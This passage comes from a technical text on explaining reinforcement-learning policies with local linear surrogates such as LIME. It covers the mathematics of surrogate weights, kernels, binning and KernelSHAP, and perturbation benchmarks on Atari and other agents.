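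To see this, give the character a third option, waiting, with Q(wait) = 10h − 6g, where g is how fast the floor beneath it is crumbling. Suppose that waiting is clearly the worst action. The average Q-value is now 10h − 2g, and the deviation for going left is x + 2g. The table shows the surrogate weights for each possible output:

| Explained output | h | x | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(left) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
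| Advantage of left, while left stays best | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q(left) minus the average Q-value | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q(left) − Q(right) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Q(left) − Q(wait) | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The deviation from the average ranks the crumbling floor first, although the floor doesn't affect the choice between left and right. Differences between two actions are easier to interpret. They show that the character moves at all because the floor is crumbling, and that it goes left because of the coin.

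A difference requires a second action for comparison. The runner-up is a natural default, or the user can name the action they expected. The user has to fix both actions before sampling, because the best action and the runner-up may change from one perturbed state to the next. An agent with 18 actions has 17 possible comparisons for each decision, and a single comparison may miss the input that ruled out most of the alternatives.

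SARFA avoids choosing a comparison. It applies the softmax function to the Q-values, which cancels any effect that all the actions share, and measures how much the chosen action's share falls when an input changes. Call this fall Δp. SARFA also measures how much the relative shares of the other actions change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It converts D into a similarity K = 1 / (1 + D), and the importance of the input is the harmonic mean:

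importance = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

An input gets a low score if it barely affects the chosen action's softmax share or if it mainly changes the other actions' shares relative to each other. In the chess position, the second condition gives a low score to a black pawn whose removal would make a different bishop move better. A linear surrogate can explain the softmax share, but not D, which measures the change among the other actions. D is never negative and is zero in the explained state, so it has no slope there for a linear equation to capture.

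A DQN agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the softmax share of a Q-value is not the probability that the agent takes that action. The share also depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions, a Q-value lead of 0.04 gives the preferred action a share of 0.51, and multiplying all the rewards by 100 would raise that share to 0.98 without changing which action the agent prefers.

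A difference between Q-values or logits is generally suited to explaining why an agent chose one action over another, while a single Q-value is suited to explaining the network's return estimate. The distinction also matters when comparing explanation methods, because Huber and colleagues found that the methods that best captured the state value were not the best for the advantage.

### Actions with several components

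When an action has several components, the user fits one surrogate to each. The docking network returns all five commands at once, so the user can fit all five surrogates on the same perturbed states. Each surrogate has nine inputs, so the explanation of a single action has 45 weights.

Separate surrogates do not show how the components work together. Suppose both stern thrusters point straight ahead, and each degree of heading error raises the force of the left one by 2 kilonewtons and lowers that of the right one by 2. The heading error then has a weight of +2 in the left thruster's explanation and −2 in the right thruster's. A seafarer who saw only the first might conclude that the vessel speeds up in response to the error, when the total forward force stays the same and the vessel turns.

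The user can avoid this by calculating a more meaningful quantity from the commands, such as the total forward force or the turning force, and fitting the surrogate to that. The heading error would then have zero weight for the forward force and a large weight for the turning force. This also helps with the angles, because the effect of changing a thruster's angle depends on its force. A thruster with force F at angle θ pushes the vessel forward with F cos θ, and a surrogate for the angle alone cannot show this dependence.

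Components can also share a fixed resource. If the radar agent always uses its whole cycle, any time added for one target must come from another target or from scanning, so each input's weights sum to zero across the surrogates. A high weight in the explanation for target 1 may therefore belong to an input that describes target 2, because target 1 gets whatever time target 2 no longer needs.

### Policies that choose at random

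A stochastic policy may choose different actions in the same state. The user can still fit the surrogate to the network's probabilities, which are fixed for a given state. If only the sampled actions are available, the labels are noisy, but a large sample averages out most of the noise. With 5,000 equally weighted samples, a standardised input and a probability near one half, the noise adds a standard error of only about 0.007 to the surrogate weight. A narrow kernel increases this error because it gives fewer samples substantial weight.

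The surrogate explains the probability of an action, not the individual draw. In the tanh example, the agent waits 27% of the time. When it waits, the surrogate shows which input changes would have made waiting more likely, but no input explains why that draw produced waiting. The same applies to the random actions that many agents take during training to explore their environment.

When the noise around a continuous policy's average action depends on the state, the size of that noise needs its own surrogate. For example, fog might make thruster commands more erratic without changing their average, and a surrogate for the average would give fog no weight.

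### Frames, memory and earlier actions

One image does not show which way a ball is moving, so Atari agents often receive several successive frames as their state. Suppose a policy's output equals the ball's velocity, calculated as its current position minus its previous position. The surrogate gives the current position a weight of +1 and the previous position a weight of −1. A reader sees two important positions, although the policy's output would be the same wherever the ball was, provided its velocity was the same.

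Perturbing each frame separately produces unrealistic motion. If the ball's position has a standard deviation of 40 pixels and the user adds independent noise of that size to both frames, the velocity varies by about 57 pixels per frame, while the real ball may move only two or three. The user can instead perturb position and velocity, reconstruct the frames from them to query the network, and fit the surrogate to position and velocity. With superpixels, the user also has to choose whether to grey out a patch in every frame, which removes the ball, or only in the latest frame, which makes the ball seem to vanish in mid-flight.

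Recurrent policies carry information between time steps in an internal memory, so the current image does not fully determine the action. Greydanus and colleagues studied agents with a memory of 256 units. To produce their maps, they blurred only the current frame and left the earlier ones intact, which measures what the current frame adds to what is already in memory.

This affects how to read one of their Pong results. As the ball approached the agent's paddle, the map highlighted little except the paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictable motion and had overfitted to its opponent. But the earlier frames were not blurred and still showed the ball's path, so an agent that tracks the ball through its memory could produce the same map.

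Greydanus and colleagues also tested the memory directly by shrinking its values by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this had the largest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. They call the result preliminary, since the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A linear surrogate could include the memory units as inputs, but the weights it assigns them would mean little to a reader who does not know what each unit represents.

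Even when a policy has no memory, its inputs often depend on its earlier actions. If the radar agent spends more time on a target because the target's tracking cost is high, the surrogate correctly gives that cost a large weight. But the cost may be high only because the agent spent too little time on the target in earlier cycles, and a surrogate for the current decision cannot show that.

### Current inputs and later rewards

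A surrogate for a policy's output cannot explain why an action leads to higher reward later, because it is fitted without the rewards. Suppose one vessel was trained to save fuel and another to protect the quay, and both learned the same policy. They would return the same commands in every perturbed state, so their surrogate weights would be identical, although braking would serve a different goal in each.

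Q-values combine information about the future into one total. Saulières describes a version of reward decomposition that compares two actions' Q-values for each type of reward. For the docking vessel, it could show whether reversing looks better because of the obstacle penalty or the reward for closeness. The method requires a separate estimate for each reward term, which standard training does not provide.

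Other methods describe where the agent is heading. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu, 2022) groups the states within a fixed number of moves by the paths the policy is likely to take, then selects a few states in each group as intermediate goals. In a maze of four rooms, these goals were the doors. Knowing that the agent is heading for a door gives an observer information about its plan that a list of input weights cannot provide.

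Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, were inspired by LIME but noted that it explains one-shot decisions, whereas an agent makes a sequence of them. They approximated the policy with a decision tree so that users could ask why the agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. The answers are still conditions on the current state. Their interface separately displays expected rewards to provide information about the future.

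Someone debugging a policy, however, often needs to know what the network is responding to now. Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could show this by planting a fault in Atari agents. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that revealed which action an expert agent would most likely take, and trained agents to predict the expert's actions. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested, without using information about future rewards.

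Their work on Ms. Pac-Man shows how such a finding can lead to the cause of a problem. Several partly trained agents kept running into ghosts. The maps suggested that the agents were ignoring the ghosts and tracking the corridors they had already cleared of dots, as a proxy for their own position. The researchers then checked the reward function and found that being caught by a ghost earned a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

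These cases are better support for asking the narrower question than for using linear surrogates. The maps did not come from a linear surrogate, and the agents with the planted fault learned by imitation instead of from rewards. LIME would find the extra pixels only if its superpixels separated them from the rest of the image.

Some faults also don't change the ranking of inputs. If a docking policy brakes in response to the berth distance but always stops two metres short, the berth distance will still rank first, as it should. The developer would have to run the simulator to notice the problem.

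## What the weights measure: mathematical results

For a policy with a short formula, such as the tanh example, a reader can calculate the surrogate weights by hand. A general result covers policies without one. If the user adds normally distributed noise to the state, each surrogate weight approaches the average slope of the explained output over the perturbed states as the number of samples grows. This result applies to a regression with no penalty that keeps every input. In real runs, the weights vary around that average slope because the number of samples is limited.

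### The average gradient

Take one input with the value s in the explained state. Draw perturbed values z from a normal distribution with mean s and standard deviation σ, and leave the kernel out for now. The least-squares slope is the covariance of z and the output f(z), divided by the variance of z:

slope = E[(z − s) f(z)] / σ²

E stands for the average over the perturbed values. The normal density p(z) has the derivative p′(z) = −(z − s) p(z) / σ², so −σ² p′(z) can replace (z − s) p(z) in the numerator:

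∫ (z − s) f(z) p(z) dz = −σ² ∫ f(z) p′(z) dz = σ² ∫ f′(z) p(z) dz

The last step is integration by parts. Its boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero much faster than a policy's output can grow. Dividing by σ² gives Stein's identity:

slope = E[f′(z)]

With several inputs, the weights are the average of the gradient, which is the list of slopes for all the inputs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) proves this for normal noise with any invertible covariance matrix. The result links SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of the input, to C-LIME, the paper's name for LIME without a kernel, bins or a penalty. In tests with small neural networks on three classification datasets, the two methods gave nearly the same explanations with as few as 100 samples.

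The theorem applies to any function that maps a list of numbers to a single number, so it covers a thruster command, a logit or a Q-value as well as a classifier's probability. A developer who has the policy network could therefore use SmoothGrad to get the same weights, and Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad converged with fewer samples.

The weights for the difference between two outputs equal the difference between the two outputs' weights, because averages add. A user who has explained Q(left) and Q(right) with the same noise can therefore explain their difference by subtracting one set of weights from the other, without fitting a third surrogate.

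The noise may also be correlated across inputs. For example, a user could perturb the berth distance and the obstacle distance together, as they vary on a real approach. As long as the noise is normal, an input that the policy ignores would still get a weight of zero in the limit, but getting close to that limit takes many more samples when two inputs are almost interchangeable.

The published theorem requires only that the policy's slope exist almost everywhere, which is too loose a condition. A policy that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary meets it, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero while the regression does not. A different form of the result, which also covers jumps, is that the surrogate weight equals the rate at which the average output over the noisy copies changes as the explained state moves. If the noise resembled the ship's sensor errors,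 the weight would measure how much the average command shifts when the true state does.

A surrogate with a low R² predicts the output poorly, but the average slope it gives can still be correct. Suppose the output is x + x² and the explained state is x = 0. The slope there is 1, and for normal noise of any size the surrogate weight is also 1, because the curvature adds as much slope on one side as it removes on the other. With noise of standard deviation 1, however, R² is only 0.33.

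Agarwal and colleagues also derive the weights under a ridge penalty. If the noise has the same size for every input, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor. If the sizes differ, it shrinks the weights of the least perturbed inputs most, which can change the ranking.

### What the kernel changes

When the noise is normal, a kernel has the same effect as a narrower noise distribution. The density of noise with standard deviation s is proportional to exp(−d²/(2s²)), and the kernel from the 2016 paper is exp(−d²/width²). Their product is another normal density, with a smaller standard deviation s_eff:

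1/s_eff² = 1/s² + 2/width²

In the limit, the weighted regression gives the same weights as an unweighted one with noise of size s_eff. With s = 1 and a width of 0.3, s_eff is 0.21. Drawing noise of that size directly is much more efficient, because with nine inputs the weighted regression's average kernel weight at those settings is less than one in a million, so 5,000 samples would leave it with almost no data.

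For the lime package's square-root kernel, the 2 in the formula becomes a 1. With nine standardised inputs and noise of one standard deviation, the default width of 2.25 gives an s_eff of 0.91, so the kernel narrows the noise by only 9%. With 16 inputs, the default kernel narrows it by 5%.

The kernel also does little to correct noise that is centred in the wrong place. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, give the centre of the combined distribution, which in the package's form of the kernel is

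(width² × centre of the noise + s² × explained state) / (width² + s²)

At the default width for nine inputs, the point around which the slopes are averaged lies 16% of the way from the centre of the noise to the explained state. A user who turns off binning but leaves the noise centred on the mean of the recorded data therefore gets the average slopes around a state close to that mean.

### Networks made of linear pieces

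Many policy networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the final layer is linear, such a network is linear wherever the same units stay active. Its slopes change only where a unit switches on or off, so these switches divide the states into regions. For a network with two hidden layers, the gradient inside a region is

W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w

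W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and w holds the weights of the output. D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one.

If all the samples fall in one region, the surrogate reproduces the network exactly there, regardless of the kernel. If they fall in several regions, each surrogate weight is an average of the network's slopes in those regions, weighted by the share of the noise distribution in each.

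Suppose a thruster produces no reverse force until the vessel is 40 metres from the quay, then adds 2 kilonewtons for each metre closer. At 45 metres the slope is zero. With noise of 2 metres, 0.6% of the distribution lies within 40 metres of the quay, and the surrogate weight is −0.012 kilonewtons per metre. With noise of 10 metres, the share is 31% and the weight is −0.62. The policy's slope is never −0.62, but a reader can tell from the weight that braking will start soon.

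Slopes with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose forward thrust falls by 3 kilonewtons for each degree of heading error in either direction. For a vessel with a perfect heading, half the perturbed states have a slope of −3 and the other half +3, so the weight on heading error is zero at every noise level. A seafarer would conclude that heading doesn't affect thrust. If heading error is the only input that matters, R² is also zero, which would expose the mistake.

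Agarwal and colleagues prove that C-LIME's weights change gradually from one state to the next, so similar states get similar explanations. If the gradient's length never exceeds G, they limit the change to G/(2σ) per unit of distance. In the heading example with noise of 1 degree, moving from no error to an error of 0.1 degrees changes the weight by 0.24, but this limit allows only 0.15. The proof leaves out a factor of 2, and a limit of G/σ holds. The corrected limit applies to ReLU networks, whose gradients are bounded, but not to policies that jump between outputs.

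### Saturated outputs

An output is saturated when it is so close to its limit that small changes in the inputs hardly move it. For example, the earlier policy tanh(3x + v) is saturated at x = 1 and v = 1, where the action is 0.999 and the slopes are 0.004 for x and 0.001 for v. With effective noise of 0.1, the surrogate weights are about 0.005 and 0.002. On a bar chart, these weights would make it look as if neither input matters, yet setting both inputs to zero would reduce the action from 0.999 to 0.

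Larger perturbations reach the steep part of the curve, so the weights rise to about 0.2 and 0.07 when the effective noise is 0.63. Their ratio stays at three to one at every noise level because the policy depends on the inputs only through 3x + v.

A vessel at full reverse is in this situation, and people are likely to ask about that command. The user can avoid the problem by explaining the input to the tanh function. This input has slopes of 3 and 1 in every state. A user without access to the network can recover it by applying the inverse of tanh to the recorded outputs, unless rounding has turned them into exactly 1.

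### Hard choices

Suppose an agent has two actions and switches between them at a straight boundary. The explained output is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. If every input has noise of the same size, only movement perpendicular to the boundary affects the label, so the surrogate weights point in that direction, which is called the boundary's normal. For a state at distance D from the boundary, the length of the list of weights, taken as a vector, is

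φ(D / s_eff) / s_eff

where φ is the standard normal density, φ(t) = exp(−t²/2) / √(2π). This formula produces the weights of 1.36 and 0.45 given earlier for the yes/no label of the tanh policy. For a state at a distance of 1, the length varies with the noise as follows:

| Effective noise | Length of the weight vector |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.10 |

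The length peaks when the noise equals the distance to the boundary. Almost no sample crosses the boundary when the noise is smaller, and larger noise spreads the same change of label over a greater distance.

The ranking of the inputs is correct at every noise level, but the size of the weights depends on how far the state is from the decision boundary. The policy may be using the same rule in two states even if berth distance has a weight of 0.24 in one and 0.0005 in the other. For a curved boundary, the surrogate averages the normals along it, with more weight where the noise is denser. An agent that takes an action only between 20 and 30 metres from the berth has two boundaries with opposite normals, and the normals cancel at 25 metres.

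### When the package bins the inputs

The average-gradient result does not apply to the lime package's default settings, which sort the inputs into bins. *Explaining the Explainer* derives the weights for a linear model when the bins come from a normal distribution, the fit has no penalty and the kernel uses the actual distance between states. Each weight is the model's slope multiplied by a difference, the input's average value inside the bin minus its average outside. Both averages use the normal distribution after the kernel has narrowed and shifted it.

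Garreau and von Luxburg tested the formula on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further inputs that do not affect its output. The weights were about 11.4 for x₁, −4.1 for x₂, and close to zero for the rest. LIME therefore identified the right inputs, but the weight of x₁ was almost three times that of x₂ in magnitude, although their slopes were equally steep. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the weight of x₂ disappear.

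An input's weight is zero when the combined distribution is centred on the middle of its bin, because the average inside then equals the average outside. For example, an input half a standard deviation above its mean falls in the third of four bins, which runs from 0 to 0.67. With noise of one standard deviation centred on the mean, a kernel width of 0.70 moves the combined distribution's centre to 0.34, the middle of that bin, so the input gets no weight however steep its slope.

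The actual LIME package measures the distance between a sample and the explained state by counting the inputs for which they fall in different bins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, the later paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, analyses this version. Its main theorem covers any bounded function, including action probabilities, yes/no labels and bounded thruster commands. The theorem assumes that the surrogate is fitted without a ridge penalty or input selection, and that the explained state lies within the recorded range.

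In this version, the kernel width affects the weights for non-linear models but not for linear ones. The number of bins, however, can reduce a linear model's weights to zero. With values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and four bins, an input just above zero lies in a bin with an average of 2.5, while the other three bins average −0.83. The weight is therefore 3.33 times the slope. With five bins, the same input lies in the middle bin. That bin averages 0, and so do the other four together, so the weight is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg saw all ten weights of a linear model fall to nearly zero when they went from four bins to five.

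Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that an input the model never uses gets a weight of zero in the limit. But if a model divides the inputs into boxes, as a decision tree does, an input can get a nonzero weight even where small changes to it have no effect. Suppose a policy brakes hard only when the berth distance is in its lowest bin and the speed is in its highest. The vessel is near the berth and almost stationary, so both inputs are in their lowest bins, and a small change to either would have no effect. With a very wide kernel, the berth distance still gets a weight of +0.25 and the speed −0.08. Garreau and von Luxburg consider such weights an artefact. The positive weight correctly reflects that the policy as a whole brakes hard more often near the berth, but it doesn't describe how the policy behaves in the state being explained.

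### KernelSHAP and images

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. Each sample keeps some inputs at their current values and replaces the others with reference values, and a list of ones and zeros records which inputs it kept. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that KernelSHAP and the on/off version of LIME solve the same regression with different sample weights. KernelSHAP gives a sample that keeps k of n inputs the weight

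(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from n. For the nine inputs of the docking vessel, the two kernels compare as follows:

| Inputs replaced | LIME, default width | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Exact match required |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.111 |
| 9 | 0.41 | Exact match required |

LIME gives a sample steadily less weight as more of its inputs are changed. KernelSHAP gives the most weight to samples that change almost nothing or almost everything, so it is not local in LIME's sense. KernelSHAP's linear model must match the output both in the explained state and at the reference, so its importances add up to the difference between those two outputs, which LIME's importances generally don't.

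The saturated tanh policy shows the practical difference. If the references are x = 0 and v = 0, the action is 0 with neither input, 0.995 with x alone, 0.762 with v alone and 0.999 with both. Adding x raises the action by 0.995 if v is absent and by 0.238 if v is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.62. The Shapley value of v is 0.38. The regression gives the same values. Its linear fit exactly matches the actions with neither input and with both, and misses each single-input action by 0.379.

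In the same state, the local slopes were 0.004 and 0.001, so small changes to the inputs would hardly affect the action. The Shapley values instead divide up the action's total distance from the reference. They are more useful to a seafarer who wants to know why the thruster is at its limit, if the reference is sensible.

An explanation of a policy must also define what it means for an input to be missing. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) averages the policy's output over the states that the agent is likely to visit, given the inputs that remain. The output averaged is the action for a deterministic policy and the probability of an action for a stochastic one. Averaging actions makes sense when they are quantities such as forces, but not when they are numbers that label joystick moves.

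Averaging over likely states avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it can give credit to an input that the policy does not use. If the berth distance and the obstacle distance are always equal and the policy uses only the first, each gets half the credit, because either one determines the other. These Shapley values therefore cannot show which of the two the policy uses. Replacing the inputs independently would give the obstacle distance zero credit.

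Image explanations also work by switching inputs on and off. Garreau and Mardaoui found in *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) that for smooth models, the weight of a superpixel resembles the sum of the integrated gradients over its pixels. The baseline is the greyed-out image, so the weight of a patch in a game screen depends on the colour that replaces it. If a patch of road is already close to that grey, hiding it changes little, even if the policy relies on the road.

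### No surrogate fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues treat eight explanation methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, as ways of approximating a model with a linear one. The methods differ in how they perturb the input and measure error, so two of them can disagree about the same action even when neither contains a mistake.

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that no matter how closely a surrogate matches the model in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst error that any surrogate of the chosen type can achieve over the whole range of inputs. The proof finds an input where the surrogate's error is at least d and builds a neighbourhood that contains it.

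In the heading example, the heading error ranges from −10 to 10 degrees, and thrust, measured relative to its value at a perfect heading, ranges from 0 to −30 kilonewtons. The best single line is constant at −15 and is off by at most 15. A surrogate fitted around a heading error of +5 degrees is exact there, with a slope of −3. At −10 degrees it predicts +30 instead of −30, so it is off by 60.

The theorem makes almost no assumptions about the model, so it covers policies, including those with hard choices. But it is weak, because the second neighbourhood may be far from any state of interest, and if the policy is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules out nothing. It still shows that asking for the best explanation of an action is pointless until someone specifies which changes to the state they care about.

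Han and colleagues suggest choosing a method whose surrogate recovers the model when the model is itself linear. LIME with normal noise and no bins does this, since the average of a constant slope is that slope. LIME with binned inputs can give the same slope a positive, negative or zero weight, so it does not meet the criterion. They add that a surrogate needs separate perturbed samples for fitting and testing, as in ordinary machine learning, and that they know of no LIME implementation that uses separate samples.

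### What a slope implies about other states

A correct gradient at one state may give no information about the policy's behaviour elsewhere. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves this for an observer who knows only that the model is some polynomial. For any output and gradient at the explained state, and any values chosen at finitely many other points, some polynomial matches them all, so the observer cannot rule out any behaviour at those points.

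The gradient becomes informative if the observer also knows that it is bounded and cannot change too quickly. Suppose a thruster command has a slope of 2 with respect to berth distance, and this slope changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. Increasing the distance by λ then changes the command by at least 2λ − 2λ², which is positive when λ is between 0 and 1. The observer can therefore predict that any increase smaller than 1 will raise the command, without querying the policy again.

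This guarantee does not extend directly to ReLU networks, because their slopes jump between regions, but it does hold for their average command under noise, which smooths out the jumps. The slope of that average changes by at most G/σ per unit of distance, according to the corrected version of the limit from Agarwal and colleagues. More noise therefore makes the surrogate weight a guide to the average command over a wider range of states, though the command in any single state may differ from that average.

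## Perturbation benchmarks

The mathematics shows what value a surrogate weight approaches, but developers also want to know whether a trained agent relies on the inputs the surrogate ranks highest. Nobody knows the correct ranking for a trained network, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Some tests alter inputs in order of their claimed importance and record how the agent's output changes. Others randomize the network's parameters and check whether the explanation changes too.

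### Insertion and parameter randomisation

The insertion test begins with a state in which every input is hidden, such as a black screen. The tester reveals the inputs in order of claimed importance and records the explained output after each step. A good ranking makes the output recover early, so the area under its curve is large. The deletion test starts with the full state and hides the inputs in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output fall quickly.

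Suppose the ball adds 6 to an agent's Q-value, the paddle adds 3 and the score display adds 1, while a black screen has a Q-value of 0. Revealing them on the black screen in that order gives Q-values of 6, 9 and 10. If we divide these by 10 and plot them in equal steps from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.67. The reverse order gives 1, 4 and 10, with an area of 0.33. Random orders average 0.5, so a useful ranking has to score higher.

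The parameter randomisation check replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the output layer and adding one layer at a time. After each step, the tester explains the same state again and compares the new importances with the originals. If they hardly differ, the explanation cannot depend much on what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the check for image classifiers in 2018, and some methods that work backwards through the network failed it. LIME should pass easily because it fits its linear model to the network's outputs, which change when the layers do, but passing does not show that an explanation ranks the features correctly.

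### LIME on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues applied both tests to DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square of the screen at a time.
- Noise Sensitivity is the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- SARFA looks for inputs that affect the chosen action specifically.
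- RISE averages the agent's outputs over many random masks.
- LIME hides superpixels by painting them black. It appears three times, because Huber and colleagues tried three algorithms for dividing the screen into superpixels (Felzenszwalb, Quickshift and SLIC).

The insertion test by Huber and colleagues revealed 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen. For LIME, it revealed the superpixels in order of importance and the pixels within each one in random order. They ran the test once with black as the fill for hidden pixels and once with random noise. They measured two outputs, the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage. They divided each Q-value by its value for the complete screen, because otherwise a few states with very high values would dominate the average. They left out the deletion test because it is too similar to the way these methods produce their maps.

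Each method has settings, such as superpixel size. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on 10 states and kept the one with the best insertion score among those that took at most three seconds per map. They had picked these states because scores on them ranked 28 versions of Occlusion Sensitivity in nearly the same order as scores on the full 1,000 Pac-Man states. However, the 10 states came from the same stream of play as the final test states, and the final test used the same score as the tuning. The results therefore show what each method can achieve when tuned for this test, and a user with default settings may do worse. The time limit also ruled out LIME's best Quickshift setting, which had a tuning score of 6.24 but took 11 seconds. The best one within the limit scored 4.23.

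The table gives the range over LIME's three segmentations. "Random maps" are rankings drawn at random, which serve as the baseline.

| Game and output | LIME, black fill | Random maps, black fill | LIME, noise fill | Random maps, noise fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, Q-value | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.53 | 0.46 to 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.06 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.22 |
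| Breakout, Q-value | 5.80 to 7.48 | 2.13 | −0.98 to −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.24 to 0.71 | 0.07 | −0.70 to −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 2.71 to 5.12 | 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.26 to 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.02 to 1.11 | 0.56 | −1.12 to −0.81 | −1.10 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.89 |

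LIME beat the random maps in all 24 comparisons (four games, two outputs and three segmentations) with the black fill, but in only eight with the noise fill. Six of those eight were in Breakout.

LIME builds its map by hiding patches with black, so the black test repeats the same kind of change. Huber and colleagues did not try another fill for LIME, but they did for Occlusion Sensitivity, and its results reversed. With black squares, its Q-value score in Pac-Man was 3.08 on the black test and 0.54 on the noise test. With grey squares, the scores were 0.32 and 2.98. LIME's poor results on the noise test may therefore come from its black fill rather than its linear surrogate.

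### Reading the scores

Scores vary widely between states. In Breakout with the black fill, LIME's best average Q-value score was 7.48 with a standard deviation of 9.6, while random maps averaged 2.13 with a standard deviation of 3.1. These standard deviations measure the spread across states, not the uncertainty of the average. If the 1,000 states were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3, so LIME's lead of more than 5 is unlikely to be chance. In Pac-Man with the noise fill, LIME with Quickshift trailed the random maps by 0.18, which would be about three standard errors if the states were independent. But successive game states are very similar, so the true uncertainty is larger, and LIME may have been no worse than random. Because scores vary so much, even a clear average lead is weak evidence about the quality of the map for any one state.

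A score of 7.48 is also strange in itself. Every Q-value curve ends at 1, because Huber and colleagues divide by the value of the complete screen. An average far above 1 suggests that the network gave many partly black screens values several times higher than that of the complete one. Huber and colleagues note that their agents sometimes gave even a fully hidden state a higher value than the original. In such cases, the output overshoots the original value instead of recovering to it as the screen fills in, and the test gives higher scores to maps that produce screens the network overvalues.

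LIME did better on Q-values than on advantages. With the black fill, it had the highest Q-value scores in Breakout and Space Invaders and scored slightly below Occlusion Sensitivity in the other two games. On advantages, SARFA had the highest scores in three of the four games. In Frostbite, it scored 1.22 and LIME at most 0.28. LIME's surrogate approximated the chosen action's Q-value, so the advantage test measured a quantity the surrogate was not fitted to. A surrogate for the difference between two actions' Q-values might have done better, but the benchmark did not include one.

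In the randomisation check, two of the three similarity measures showed LIME's maps changing as they should, but the third stayed high. It compares histograms of oriented gradients, which record the position and direction of edges in an image. All of LIME's maps for a given state use the same superpixels, and every pixel in a superpixel has the same importance, so the maps have edges in the same places whatever the weights are. Huber and colleagues think this probably explains the high similarity. They had calibrated the measures on pairs of random maps, which scored close to zero. For LIME, a fairer reference would be pairs of maps with the same superpixels and random weights.

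The check exposed a weakness in Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. The method sums the output changes for all actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Filling the perturbed regions with black instead of blur made almost no difference.

### XRL-Bench: agents with numerical inputs

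Quantitative comparisons of this kind are still uncommon. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most work on saliency maps for deep reinforcement learning agents proposes new maps or new agents, and uses the maps mainly for exploration.

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested LIME on four agents whose states, like the docking vessel's, are lists of numbers. Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, has 4 inputs. Lunar Lander has 8, Flappy Bird has 12, and the commercial basketball game Dunk City Dynasty has 520. The benchmark's six other methods were integrated gradients, SARFA, the blurring method and three variants of SHAP.

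The benchmark measures fidelity with two pairs of tests. The first pair sets inputs to zero and records how often the agent keeps its action. It should rarely do so when the top-ranked inputs are zero, and often when the bottom-ranked ones are. The second pair adds a little normal noise to the inputs and records how far the output moves. Each score covers every possible number of altered inputs. LIME's results were:

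| Agent | Action kept, top inputs zero (lower is better) | Action kept, bottom inputs zero (higher is better) | Output change, noise on top inputs (higher is better) | Output change, noise on bottom inputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunk City Dynasty | 0.215 | 0.779 | 0.954 | 0.274 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| Cart Pole | 0.613 | 0.564 | 0.646 | 0.329 |
| Flappy Bird | 0.559 | 0.511 | 3.017 | 2.038 |

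LIME had the best scores of the seven methods for Dunk City Dynasty and Lunar Lander when noise was added to the inputs. When inputs were replaced with zeros, it came second for Dunk City Dynasty but last for Cart Pole on the top inputs.

XRL-Bench does not include a random ranking as a baseline, but its paired scores allow a comparison with one. A random ranking should score the same on average whether its top or bottom inputs are perturbed. In Cart Pole and Flappy Bird, the agent kept its action more often when LIME's top inputs were set to zero than when the bottom ones were, so LIME's ranking was worse than random on this test. On the noise test with the same two agents, it was well above random.

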